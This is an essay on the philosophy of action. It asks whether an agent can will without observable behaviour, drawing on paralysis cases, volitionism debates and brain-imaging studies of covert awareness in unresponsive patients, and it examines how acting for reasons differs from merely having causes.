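# Willing without visible behaviour, and having reasons as against merely having causes

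## What is meant by willing, by a reason and by a cause

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. One of its questions is whether an agent (a person, or anything else that can act) can will something without any observable change in its behaviour. Another is what distinguishes an agent that acts for reasons from a thing whose behaviour only has causes, and into which group other animals, plants and machines fall.

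A stuck shed door can raise both questions. A woman has left her coat in the shed and is pulling on the handle with both hands, but the door does not move. Anyone watching could still tell that she is trying, because her shoulders are up and her face is red. But her pull could be too weak for anyone to see, or her arms could fail to respond at all without her having noticed yet. At some point in this series, she would look just like someone standing in front of the door. The first question is whether her willing stops at that point too.

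The door won't open because damp has swollen the wood against the frame, and she is pulling it because she wants her coat. Both explanations use "because", but the door does not stay shut for the damp in the way that she pulls for her coat. This report's second question is what that difference consists in.

### Wishing, intending, deciding, trying

An agent wills when it sets itself to do something, whether by deciding, intending or trying. Wishing does not count as willing. The woman can wish the door open without touching it, as people wish for good weather. James, in *The Principles of Psychology*, distinguished the two by what the person believes. A person who desires something wills it if she believes it is in her power, and only wishes for it if she senses that it is unattainable. By that test the woman wills as long as she believes the door can be moved, even if someone has nailed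 it shut from the inside. James added that what we will soon becomes real, either at once or after some preliminaries, but this does not hold for a door that is nailed shut.

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, distinguished willing from wishing by what the person does with the means she has. He argued that a good will has worth in itself, whatever its results, and imagined one so poorly equipped by nature that its greatest effort achieved nothing. Such a will keeps its full worth, provided that it is "not a mere wish" but "the summoning up of all the means insofar as they are in our control". Kant's subject here is moral worth, and his example does not show that someone can will without moving, because a will can achieve nothing even when the body is straining. He does offer a way to tell willing from wishing that does not depend on success. But he leaves open whether a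 person has anything left to summon when injury has put every bodily means out of her control.

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) introduces intending under three heads: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The woman may intend to plane the door next spring, she is pulling it intentionally now, and she is pulling it with the intention of getting her coat. Only an intention for the future can exist without any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses what the American philosopher Donald Davidson called "pure intending", where the person has taken no step towards acting, such as someone who means to write a book review and has yet to open the book. A still simpler case is a plan to blink at three tomorrow afternoon, which needs no preparation. Such an intention is more than a strong desire, since the person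 has committed herself, but a bystander watching her all day would see no sign of it.

Some philosophers, including Michael Thompson, deny that intention is a mental state and hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. Thompson allows this progress to be so slight that it would be odd to describe the person as doing the thing. So on this account, as on the view that intention is a mental state, an intention to do something next year requires no movement now.

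Deciding, the event of settling what to do, also needs no visible behaviour, since a person can do it in bed with her eyes shut. Deciding differs from intending, because people often act intentionally without having settled anything beforehand, as when someone waves to a friend. To account for such cases, philosophers often follow John Searle in distinguishing a prospective intention, to do something later, from an intention in action, to be doing it now.

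In *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer would not have counted decisions or intentions for the future as willing. He wrote that resolutions about the future are deliberations about what one will at some time will, "not real acts of will". A real act of will is at once a movement of the body, a single event that the agent knows both directly from within and by perceiving her body. His answer to the first question, whether someone can will without visible behaviour, is therefore a flat "no". But since he sets resolutions aside, he does not dispute that someone can plan next spring's carpentry while sitting still. He would object only to the claim that a person can will to move her arm now while the arm stays where it is, which is the claim in dispute.

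The claim is about trying, which means making an attempt, whether or not the intended movement or result follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a minimal analysis: someone who tried to turn on the light did something directed at turning on the light. Usually that something is a visible movement, such as flipping a switch. If her arm is paralysed and she does not know it, it may be only the activation of certain neural systems in her brain. An older tradition holds that the agent first produces a volition, a distinct mental act of will that starts or sustains the movement and that she can detect by introspection. Whether such acts exist is a separate dispute. "She tried, and nothing moved" makes sense on both views, but on the minimal view we learn from it only what she was aiming at, not what sort of event the trying was.

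Failed attempts and mental actions are both candidates for willing that nobody can see. Mental actions are things an agent does on purpose that need not involve moving, such as adding in the head or imagining a scene. The agent may succeed completely at these while a bystander sees nothing.

### Three senses of "observable"

The scope of the first question depends on what "observable" means. In the everyday sense, an observable behavioural change is a change in movement, speech or output that a bystander could notice without instruments that read the brain or a machine's internals. By this standard, the woman whose arms do not respond shows no observable change.

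If her trying consists in neural activity, a suitable device could in principle detect it, even though no one can see it. In an artificial neural network, the corresponding readings are of its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The idea that willing could leave no trace even at this level is much bolder, since it would mean that a mind can do something in which its body or machinery takes no part. Believing that people sometimes will things without visible movement does not commit anyone to this bolder idea.

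In a third sense, what is observable includes what the agent would do in other circumstances. Suppose two people are standing by the shed with their hands in their pockets, and only one of them intends to plane the door in spring. Their current behaviour doesn't distinguish them, and perhaps a scanner wouldn't either. But they would respond differently if someone asked about their plans or offered to lend them a plane. Someone suspicious of hidden mental events can accept intentions understood this way, because the difference is still one of behaviour, though in circumstances that have not arisen. However, doors can also differ in this way. A swollen door would open after a dry month and a nailed one would not, though neither wills anything. A difference in what would happen is therefore some evidence of an intention, but falls far short of proving one.

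### Three kinds of reason, and "the reason why"

A "reason" can be the answer to at least three different questions about an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes them using the example of Othello, who in Shakespeare's play kills his wife Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she has been unfaithful.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. There was no normative reason for Othello to kill Desdemona, for example, because she was innocent. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, though some think they depend partly on what the agent reasonably believes. A normative reason need not be decisive. The fact that a joke is funny counts in favour of telling it, but may be outweighed by the fact that it will embarrass someone.

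Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was that she had been unfaithful. This is his motivating reason, the consideration in light of which an agent in fact acted. It is false, and philosophers disagree over whether a falsehood can be a reason or only an apparent one. Either way, when he decides what to do, he thinks about what she has done and not about his own beliefs.

An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why something happened. Othello killed Desdemona because he believed she had been unfaithful and because he was jealous, so both facts are explanatory reasons for the killing. Othello himself took her infidelity, not his belief or his jealousy, to count in favour of killing her. On the usual view, the infidelity cannot explain anything because it never took place.

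Motivating and explanatory reasons can differ even when the agent has made no mistake. In the encyclopedia's next example, John punches Peter on finding out that Peter has betrayed him, and Peter really has. John's motivating reason is a fact about Peter, namely that he betrayed John. That John knows of the betrayal is a fact about John, and it explains the punch but is not the reason for which he punches Peter. Often, though, a single consideration is a reason in more than one of these senses. Alvarez (2008) gives the case of someone who eats more spinach because she needs iron. Her need is both a reason for her to eat it and the reason for which she does.

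Some writers use "explanatory reason" only for what explains an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention a much broader usage, in which anything that features in the explanation of anything counts. The broader usage is more useful for comparing people with things. In this sense, there are explanatory reasons why a bridge collapsed, such as a corroded cable and a heavy lorry, but the bridge had no motivating reasons.

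A cause is whatever brings an event about, whether or not it counts in favour of anything. In everyday English, "the reason why" can introduce either a cause or a motivating reason. The damp is the reason why the door won't open, and the coat is the reason why she is pulling, but only the coat is something that anybody took to favour anything. "Cause" can also simply mean "reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action points out, such as when people say that John has cause to be offended by Jane's behaviour. Asking whether what follows "because" counted in favour of the behaviour for whoever or whatever was behaving usually clears up which is meant. This test and the definitions leave open the long-running question of whether the reasons people act for are among the causes of what they do.

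Even an explanation that mentions a person's character or habits may not give her reason. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Jess goes to the hospital, and four explanations could all be true: she goes to reassure her father, because she always goes on Tuesdays, because she is a dutiful daughter, and because he is in intensive care. Only the last gives the consideration that, in her view, counted in favour of going. She could also be wrong about her reason. If she went only out of habit but sincerely gave her father's condition as her reason, she would be confabulating, which means giving a false account of why one did something while believing it to be true.

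### Two readings of "acting for a reason"

To act for a reason is to act because of a motivating reason, and not only in a way that happens to fit it. Kant makes a parallel point about morality. He holds that an action must be done for the sake of the moral law and not merely conform to it, since otherwise the conformity is "contingent and precarious". It is difficult to say how much acting "because of" a reason requires.

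On a modest reading, an agent acts for a reason if its beliefs and wants guide what it does. In Davidson's early account, a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some sort (a want, a value, a sense of duty) and a belief that this action is of that sort. The woman wants her coat and believes that pulling will open the door. She would not be pulling if she did not care about the coat or if she thought the door was nailed shut. None of this requires her to think about reasons.

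The demanding reading adds that the agent must be aware of the consideration as a reason, as something that counts in favour of what she does. Suppose a person vacuums early in the morning because she will have no time later, although she knows that the noise will disturb a considerate neighbour. She gives the neighbour some weight but goes ahead anyway. To do that, she has to see the disturbance as a point against vacuuming, which seems to be more than having one desire that is weaker than another. The woman at the shed meets this standard if she sees the fact that her coat is inside as what makes pulling worth the trouble.

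Adults mostly satisfy both readings in daily life, so the choice between them seldom matters there. It matters a great deal for simpler animals. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a spider crossing a table controls the movements of its own legs, and that those movements are aimed at getting it from one place to another. That is action in some weak sense. It is uncertain whether a spider has the beliefs and wants that the modest reading requires, and being aware of a reason as a reason is much more demanding. Two people can agree on everything a creature does and still disagree about whether it acts for reasons, because they hold it to different standards.

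### Why an inner cause is not enough

The two questions turn out to be connected when there is no visible movement. Suppose the woman's arm lies still while an instrument registers a burst of activity in her brain. The reading shows that something happened in her. But much brain activity, such as a seizure, is not willed, so something more has to make this event her attempt.

An intention can cause exactly what was intended without the person doing it intentionally, so willing cannot be defined as the kind of inner event that normally makes arms move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action describes a well-known case. A waiter intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The prospect of alarming this irritable man unnerves him so badly that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over. His intention caused him to knock over the glasses, but he did not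 do it intentionally. Philosophers who explain action by its causes reply that the intention has to cause the movement "in the right way", but they have not agreed on what the right way is.

If an inner cause can have the right content and the right effect without the result being an action, then an inner event with no visible effect needs more than its place in a causal chain to count as willing. One candidate is that the agent is doing it for a purpose. The woman's effort, wherever in her it takes place, is for the sake of the coat, and she would give it up if she learned that the coat was at home, whereas a seizure would continue whatever she learned.

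## Trying to raise an arm that does not move

Some patients try to move a limb, fail, and do not know they have failed. In 1855 the French physician Octave Landry described a patient who could move his limbs but could not feel them moving. He could easily touch his thumb to each of his fingers with his eyes open, but when he made the same movement with his eyes closed, the thumb met the finger only by chance. If Landry stopped him from making a movement, he believed the limb had moved as he intended. James quotes the report in his chapter on the will.

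In the neater version that philosophers usually tell, a doctor asks a patient with no feeling in his arm to close his eyes and raise his hand to his head, but holds the arm still. When the patient opens his eyes, he is astonished to find that the arm has not moved. This version comes from an earlier chapter of James's book, where he says that all reports of such patients seem to mention the illusion of having moved. The passage he quotes from Landry mentions no astonishment. In the chapter on the will, the astonished patient is a boy in the care of the German physician Adolf Strümpell, and the boy had made the opposite mistake. He had not suspected that people were carrying him about the room and laying him on a table while he was blindfolded. But he also thought that he was opening and shutting his hand while someone held his fingers still, so the usual story is a fair composite. It does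 not hold for everyone with this condition, since another of Strümpell's patients could not move the arm at all unless the eyes were open.

James used these cases to argue that people need sensations to guide a series of movements. Later philosophers were more interested in the fact that the patient seems to have tried. Ruben explains in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying* that merely intending to do something gives nobody grounds for surprise at finding it undone, because people often put things off or lose heart. A man who is surprised to find that his arm has not moved must therefore have done more than intend to move it. Philosophers sometimes call an attempt like this, which results in no action, a "naked trying".

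Landry's patient shows that a person can try to move a limb without the limb moving. But he was not paralysed, so his muscles contracted, and a doctor holding the limb could presumably feel it pull. To find a better example of someone who tries with no observable change at all, we have to turn to paralysis.

Even when a paralysed arm does not move, a bystander can often see other movements. James describes a paralysed man who tries harder and harder to move his arm. The arm lies still, but he frowns, heaves his chest and clenches his other fist. James quotes the neurologist David Ferrier, who asked patients paralysed on one side to close the paralysed fist and found that they closed the good one without realising it. But James also cites another neurologist, Henry Charlton Bastian, on people whose legs are completely paralysed. According to Bastian, such a person has only a sense of his own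 powerlessness when he wills to move a leg, and his volition is "a mere mental act" without any feeling of expended energy. If Bastian is right, a person can will to move a leg without frowning or clenching anything.

James thought that all these people will in the full sense. On his account, willing is complete once the idea of the movement prevails in the mind, and whether the movement follows is "quite immaterial". He counted it as true willing when he willed to write and did, when he willed to sneeze and did not, and when he willed a distant table to slide across the floor towards him and it did not move. The table example is hard to reconcile with his claim at the start of the chapter that we will only what we believe to be in our power.

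### The argument from the still arm

Volitionists hold that a volition lies behind every bodily action, and they argue for this from the case of the held arm. When the doctor told the patient to raise his arm, the patient did something, but his arm did not move. So what he did was not a movement of his arm. He does the same thing when nobody is holding the arm and it goes up. So every raising of an arm includes something that is not a movement of the arm.

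The claim about other days extends the argument from a rare failure to everything people do with their bodies. It is plausible because the doctor's grip is outside the patient. If the doctor had let go a moment earlier, the arm would have risen, and nothing in the patient up to that moment would have been different.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what is left over if he subtracts the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. A volitionist will answer that it is the act of will. Wittgenstein would probably have rejected this answer, since he added that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it.

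Earlier volitionists had relied on introspection to find acts of willing. H. A. Prichard held that performing these inner acts is all anyone ever does in acting. Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle attacked the appeal to introspection so effectively that it seemed finished. Cleveland (1986), in *Acting, Willing and Trying*, credits Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby with reviving the position by arguing from trying instead. This helped them because "trying", unlike "volition", is a word people use without having a theory.

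McCann (1975), in *Trying, Paralysis, and Volition*, complained that philosophers had paid almost no attention to actual cases of paralysis. He thought they had discussed paralysed people's attempts a priori, in a way that let them avoid admitting that volitions exist. He argued that these attempts have substantially the same features as undisputed attempts, and that people are generally trying to move when they move intentionally. He concluded that paralysed people's attempts are sound evidence that volitions typically occur when people move their bodies.

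O'Shaughnessy argued that people try even when they succeed easily. Suppose an onlooker has good grounds for believing that a man's arm may be paralysed. When the man is asked to raise it, she says, "He'll try, at any rate." The arm goes up without difficulty. What she said was true, and her doubts cannot have made him try, so he would have been trying even if she had not been there. This also answers Wittgenstein's remark. It is odd to say that someone tried to raise his arm when nobody expected him to fail, but it can still be true.

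Hornsby went further and placed the action itself inside the body. We use "move" both for what a person does to her arm and for what the arm does. On Hornsby's account, the arm's moving is an effect of the person's moving it, and her moving it is her trying, which is an internal event. If her trying does not make the arm move, there is no action. Ruben quotes Hornsby as saying that "even if all actions are tryings, not all tryings are actions".

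Davidson said that we never do more than move our bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, replies that the body is part of nature too. A physiotherapist's patient may try to move her arm and fail, so whether her arm moves is also up to nature. It does not follow that we never do more than try, even if every action involves trying. A man who slams a door and wakes the baby has woken the baby, even though whether the baby heard the door was up to nature.

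### Whether the attempt is itself a movement

Schopenhauer identified a real act of will with a movement of the body. He can easily account for Landry's patient, whose muscles contracted even though the limb did not move, because the act of will still appeared in the man's body. Complete paralysis is harder for him because no muscle in the limb contracts, so he would have to say that the paralysed person only wished or resolved to move. But James points out that the paralysed man discovers his failure when he does not feel the sensations he expected. Someone who had only resolved to move would not yet expect any.

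A defender of Schopenhauer could reply that the bodily movement is in the brain. Cleveland and George Wilson gave answers of this sort, identifying trying with something physical that the agent does. This is attractive in ordinary cases. When a man tries to open a door by turning the handle, his trying seems to be just his turning of the handle. In the paralysed man, Wilson says, there is electrochemical activity in the brain, and the man intends that activity to make his arm rise. He need not know that the activity is in his brain, as long as he is aware of doing something to raise his arm.

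Ruben doubts that the man has any such intention. Perhaps he only intends to raise his arm in some way, and has no intention about the particular event in his head. Ruben admits that the two sides may only be stating opposing intuitions here. His more serious objection is that a person does not perform everything inside him that his acting depends on. If Smith moves his arm, we might loosely say that he fired the neurons that moved it, just as we say that a man who turned on a light alerted a prowler he knew nothing about. We can say this because each of them did something intentionally. The paralysed man moved nothing, so there is no intentional movement to make the firing of his neurons something he did.

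This damages Wilson's view, but any volitionist who thinks that volitions are events in the brain must also explain why a volition, out of everything going on in the patient's head, is something the patient does. The dispute hardly affects whether someone can will without visible behaviour, because Wilson and Cleveland's "movement" takes place inside the skull, and a bystander sees a still arm on either theory.

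### Ryle's objections

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle asked whether an act of will is itself voluntary. Volitionists say a movement is voluntary because an act of will brings it about. If the act of will is voluntary for the same reason, another act of will must have brought it about, and another before that, without end. If the act of will is not voluntary, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary.

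Applied to Landry's patient, the objection is that he would have had to will to try before he could try. A volitionist can deny this by saying that movements are voluntary because of the volitions behind them, but volitions may be voluntary in themselves, just as a lamp makes a table visible without needing a second lamp to be seen. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain what makes volitions voluntary, which is what Ryle wanted to understand.

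Hornsby has another way to avoid the problem. If a trying that moves nothing is not an action, nobody has to explain what made it voluntary. But the argument from the still arm began with the claim that the patient did something. If his trying was not an action, he did something only in the weak sense in which a man who snored all night did something, and we can no longer use the case as an example of an act of will.

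Gideon Yaffe accepts naked tryings, and his account shows that someone can believe in completely unsuccessful attempts without believing in volitions. As Ruben reconstructs his view, a person tries when her intention moves or guides her towards carrying it out. In a paralysed patient, the intention may do no more than make a nerve release acetylcholine, the chemical that normally activates the muscle. There is no mental act here besides the intention and what it sets going, so Ryle's regress does not arise. Yaffe still has to say what it takes for an intention to move someone in the right way, the difficulty raised by the waiter who staggered into the glasses.

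Ryle also complained, in a passage quoted in *Trying and mental causation*, that nobody can report their volitions. Volitions are supposed to be conscious, so people should know when they perform them. Yet a believer in volitions finds it hard to say how long ago he performed his last one, or how many he performs when reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards.

People report attempts that fail. Ruben quotes a patient who could not move his fingers and said, "I knew what I was trying to do", adding that he could feel no effort in it. Ruben thinks that trying has no characteristic feeling. If it had one, and if people try whenever they act, they would notice it every time they picked up a cup. The lack of such a feeling would explain why nobody can count the volitions involved in reciting a nursery rhyme. But a volitionist who accepts this explanation can no longer appeal to what acting feels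 like to support the claim that the same act of will is present whenever an arm rises.

### Feeling an effort, and believing one has moved

In James's time many psychologists thought that people could feel the brain's outgoing command to the muscles. Hermann von Helmholtz supported this view with evidence from patients with a paralysed eye muscle. When such a patient tries to turn his paralysed right eye to the right, the eye stays still and objects seem to fly to the right. Helmholtz concluded that the patient judges where he is looking by the effort of will alone, since the effort has had no effect beyond the nervous system. James replied that everyone had forgotten the other eye. The examiner covers it during the test, but it still turns, and sensations from it could produce the illusion.

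James also cited an experiment by Gley and Marillier on a man who could move his arms but had no feeling in them. They blindfolded him and gave him three bottles to lift, two empty ones weighing 250 grams each and one full of mercury weighing 1,850 grams. In two series of six trials, many days apart, he found all three equally heavy. If he had been able to feel his commands to his muscles, he should have noticed that the full bottle needed a much stronger command. James concluded that nobody feels these commands, and that all feelings of effort come back from muscles, often those of the chest and throat.

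*Motor commands contribute to human position sense* (2006) reports evidence against James. Gandevia and colleagues studied people whose hand was paralysed and anaesthetised, so that it could neither move nor send back any sensation. When these people tried to move the hand, they felt its position change. James could still have pointed to sensations from a tensed chest, but it is hard to see how these could make people feel that their hand had moved. Trying to move a limb can apparently change where a person feels it to be, even when the attempt has no effect on the limb.

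The feeling can also occur when nobody has asked the person to try anything. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) applied electric currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had really moved, although electrodes recording from their muscles detected no activity. Discover reports that a 76-year-old man, when asked, said he had not moved but had felt a desire to roll his tongue in his mouth, and that a 42-year-old man exclaimed after a stronger pulse that his hand had moved.

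Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies further forward, had the opposite effect. The patients' mouths and limbs moved, but they firmly denied it. Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010), in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, produced a related illusion without surgery. They used nerve blocks to cut off signals to and from an arm or a leg, then applied magnetic pulses over the motor and premotor cortex. The volunteers felt the limb move even though it stayed still.

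These results weaken the argument from surprise. Ruben considers the objection that Landry's patient may only have believed, falsely, that he had tried, and answers that nobody can be wrong about having tried. Anyone who disagrees, he says, must explain how an otherwise rational person could make such a mistake. Desmurget's results suggest how that explanation might begin. The 42-year-old would presumably have been surprised to see his hand lying still, and whatever happened in him began when a surgeon stimulated his brain with an electrode.

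But he said that his hand had moved, not that he had tried to move it. The current may even have caused him to try. Landry's patient, moreover, had no electrode in his brain. He had a movement in mind and meant to carry it out, and by far the simplest explanation of his mistake is that he tried to move. His surprise is good evidence that he tried, though not proof.

### Attempting to speak and imagining it

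A sceptic might say that a paralysed person who claims to be trying to move is only imagining the movement. Imagining is a mental action, but it is not an attempt to move. The woman can lie in bed and imagine pulling the shed door without trying to open it. If trying without movement were only imagining, it would not be evidence that anyone can will to move while lying still.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, compared attempted speech with imagined speech. They were working on brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into words for people who can no longer speak clearly. Their four participants had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. Three could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand their speech. The fourth, T17, had the motor neurone disease ALS and was on a ventilator.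 T17 could not speak at all and communicated only by moving the eyes.

*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* had judged it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-motor regions, but Kunz and colleagues found activity from imagined speech there. In one experiment, participants either attempted to say one of seven short English words or said it inwardly. For one participant, a program identified 97.9 per cent of the words attempted aloud and 72.6 per cent of those spoken inwardly while imagining the movements, compared with the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in both conditions, but the pattern was weaker when the word was imagined. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also identified imagined sentences at better than chance. So far, these results are compatible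 with the sceptic's position, since an attempt might just be a stronger act of imagination.

But the researchers had recorded attempts and inner speech in separate blocks, and the average firing of neurons drifts over time, so they could have missed a difference between the two. When they repeated the experiment with both kinds of trial mixed at random, they found a difference in average activity, which they call a "motor-intent dimension", that separated attempts from inner speech whichever word was involved. It was about as large as the differences between words in three of the participants, and larger in the fourth.

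In the people who could still make sounds, some of this difference might come from moving the mouth, so T17's results are the most important. T17 showed the difference too, although an observer could not have told T17's attempts from T17's inner speech. This is only one person, and "motor intent" is the researchers' interpretation. The recordings show that instructions to attempt a word and to imagine it put the brain into different states, but part of that difference might be preparation for speaking, or concentration, rather than the attempt itself. Still, they are strong evidence against the sceptic's claim that an attempt with no movement is only an imagined movement. Kunz and colleagues could also use the difference to train an interface to respond to attempted speech and ignore inner speech with high accuracy, so a person who cannot move her mouth could speak through the device by trying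 to, and keep her thoughts to herself.

### When the arm does rise

A critic of volitions can accept all of this and still deny that anything of the kind happens when the arm goes up. She may say that a person's trying to raise his arm is simply his raising it when he succeeds, and is something less only when he fails. Ruben objects that this divides tryings into two kinds for no independent reason, when they seem to belong together. But how they seem is weak evidence here. The patient cannot tell with his eyes shut whether his arm has risen, but it does not follow that the same inner act took place either way, because things of different kinds can seem alike, as a wax apple and a real one can.

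Ruben has a better argument, which does not rely on appearances. A man tries to stop a flood by lowering a barrier with one hand while he closes a sluice with the other. He makes one attempt but performs two actions. The attempt cannot be identical to both, because they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to identify it with one rather than the other. So a successful attempt is not always identical to a movement by which the person made it. But raising an arm is a single, simple action, so the flood example leaves open whether trying to raise an arm and raising it are one event.

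O'Shaughnessy's example of the onlooker does not show that everyone who raises an arm performs a separate act of trying, either. The onlooker was right that the man would try. But on the minimal analysis of trying, this means only that he would do something directed at raising his arm, and raising it is itself such a thing. The paralysed person's attempt must be something other than a movement of the arm, because the arm does not move. This is enough to show that people can will to move while a bystander sees nothing, but when the arm does rise, raising it may still be the only thing the person does.

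## Unresponsive patients who imagine playing tennis when asked

Landry's patient could tell his doctor what he had tried to do, and T17, who could not speak, could answer by moving the eyes. Some people with severe brain injuries can do neither. A person in a vegetative state sleeps, wakes and opens her eyes, but shows no sign of awareness. If a doctor asks her to squeeze his hand, she does not respond. She may not have understood him, or she may have understood but been unable to move, and the doctor cannot tell which by watching her.

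In 2006 the British neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tried to tell them apart with a task that needs no movement. They put a young woman diagnosed as vegetative into a functional MRI scanner, which shows where the brain is more active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. They told her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. Each imagining task lasted thirty seconds and ended with a cue to rest. The researchers then compared her brain activity during these periods with her activity at rest.

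The researchers chose these two tasks because they activate different regions of a healthy brain. Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which is involved in imagining coordinated movements. Imagining a walk through a house activates other regions, including one that is also active when people find their way around real places. When the researchers asked the woman to imagine each task, her brain showed the matching pattern. Her brain activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of twelve healthy volunteers.

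In a 2010 study, Martin Monti and colleagues gave similar tasks to 54 patients. Some were vegetative and others were minimally conscious, meaning that they showed inconsistent signs of awareness. Five of the 54 produced the right patterns. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, count two of the five as vegetative and three as minimally conscious. Doctors did not strictly need the scanner to detect awareness in at least one of them. Hawkins (2026) points out in *Can she hear me?* that this patient had been diagnosed as vegetative but met the criteria for the minimally conscious state when doctors did a more rigorous bedside examination.

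One of the five also answered yes-or-no questions about simple facts of his life, such as his father's name. Monti's team told him to use one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no". On five of the six questions, the scan matched the correct answer. On the sixth, it showed almost no activity in the relevant regions.

### From a brain scan to an act of will

The healthy volunteers in these experiments show that someone can will something with no visible change in behaviour. They lay still, and a bystander could not have told when they were imagining tennis and when they were resting, but they were doing on purpose what the researchers had asked. Nobody doubts this, because the volunteers could say so afterwards, and only the lack of such a report makes the patients a harder case.

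The argument that the patients also exercised their will depends on comparing them with the volunteers. When volunteers follow the instruction, their brains show the tennis pattern, and when they rest, the pattern goes away. The pattern appeared and went away at the same times in the woman's brain. The simplest explanation is that she also understood the instruction, remembered it and followed it. If she followed it for thirty seconds at a time, she was doing something on purpose, although she lay still.

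This is an argument from an effect to its cause, but other causes might produce the same effect. Nachev and Husain, in their *Comment on "Detecting awareness in the vegetative state"*, argued that the evidence did not securely establish that the woman was aware, or that she was capable of intention. Perhaps the word "tennis" had set off the tennis pattern automatically, without her understanding that she was being asked to do anything. Words can have effects of this general kind. *Cogito ergo sum by MRI*, a commentary on Monti's study, points out that hearing their own name activates the cerebral cortex of some vegetative patients, and that this does not necessarily reveal any conscious experience.

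Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in their *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words typically last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The woman's brain activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until the cue to rest, and occurred in the regions that people use to imagine movements and places. When they played a healthy volunteer sentences such as "The man played tennis", without asking the volunteer to imagine anything, they found no sustained activity anywhere in the brain.

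One volunteer with an uninjured brain is a weak test, because a healthy person can easily ignore a dull sentence and an injured brain might react to it differently. But the point about timing is good, though Owen and colleagues overstated it when they called an automatic explanation "impossible". Such an explanation requires a word to keep the brain's regions for imagined movement active for half a minute in someone who does not know what she is supposed to do. Owen and colleagues knew of no data showing that a word can do this.

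Nachev and Husain had also asked for proof that the same activation cannot occur without the behaviour. Owen and colleagues objected that such proof would take an infinite number of experiments. That is true if the critics want proof that it never happens. But researchers can measure how often it happens, and a doctor needs to know that rate to interpret a positive result.

The case of Monti's patient answers the objection better. His cue to reply was the neutral word "answer" whether the correct reply was "yes" or "no", so the cue could not have determined which pattern appeared. To answer a question about his father's name by imagining tennis, he had to understand the question, know the fact, and remember which kind of imagery stood for which answer. He imagined tennis for a further purpose, to give an answer, just as the woman pulled at the shed door for the sake of her coat. If the two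 patterns had appeared at random, they would have matched all five answers only about one time in 32, which makes the result persuasive, though it comes from only one man.

### How many patients respond, and how many the tests miss

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Each patient had a functional MRI scan, an electroencephalogram (EEG), or both. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The tasks included imagining playing tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and actually trying to open and close it, as the paralysed people in the last section tried to move. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60, or 25 per cent, responded on at least one of the brain tests.

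Researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. The patient's brain responds to commands, but her body does not visibly respond. In the survey by Schnakers and colleagues, most experts preferred the term "covert awareness", which presupposes that such patients are aware. Many of these patients had already shown awareness in their behaviour. About half of Bodien's 60 patients were minimally conscious and did things such as following objects with their eyes, although they did not obey commands.

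The other 181 patients' lack of a detected response does not show that they were not trying to do anything. Bodien and colleagues gave the same kinds of brain test to 112 patients who could visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly, and only 43 (38 per cent) responded. Squeezing a hand takes a moment, but these tests require a patient to remember an instruction and keep her attention on it for minutes. Patients' alertness also rises and falls, and the researchers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid counting chance activity as a response. Even among healthy volunteers, the centres had detected responses in 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the study.

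Hawkins describes an earlier study in which three patients' brain scans showed no sign that they were following commands. One of them later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and had tried to do it. Her memory of that time may be unreliable, but if it is accurate, she had willed something that neither her doctors nor the scanner could detect.

### Positive results when nobody gave a command

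False positives would damage the case for willing more than missed responses do. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often they occur in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They rebuilt ten published methods of detecting command-following in an EEG and ran them on recordings from patients who had been given no commands, laying a timetable of imaginary commands over each recording. Any "response" the methods found was therefore false.

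In a first group of 974 hospital patients, seven of the methods flagged between 0 and 6.9 per cent of those they analysed, and the other three flagged 13.8, 22.2 and 23.3 per cent. The rates were similar in 730 new patients. Among people in a coma a day after a cardiac arrest, the same three methods flagged between 11.5 and 27.3 per cent. Testing a patient repeatedly and counting any positive result made the problem much worse. One method flagged 14.1 per cent of patients after one run and 62.9 per cent after seven.

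The method with the 23.3 per cent rate had treated several estimates from a single command as if they were independent. When the researchers corrected this, the method flagged only 0.8 per cent of the new patients. It still detected 93.4 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting, but it seldom distinguished imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right.

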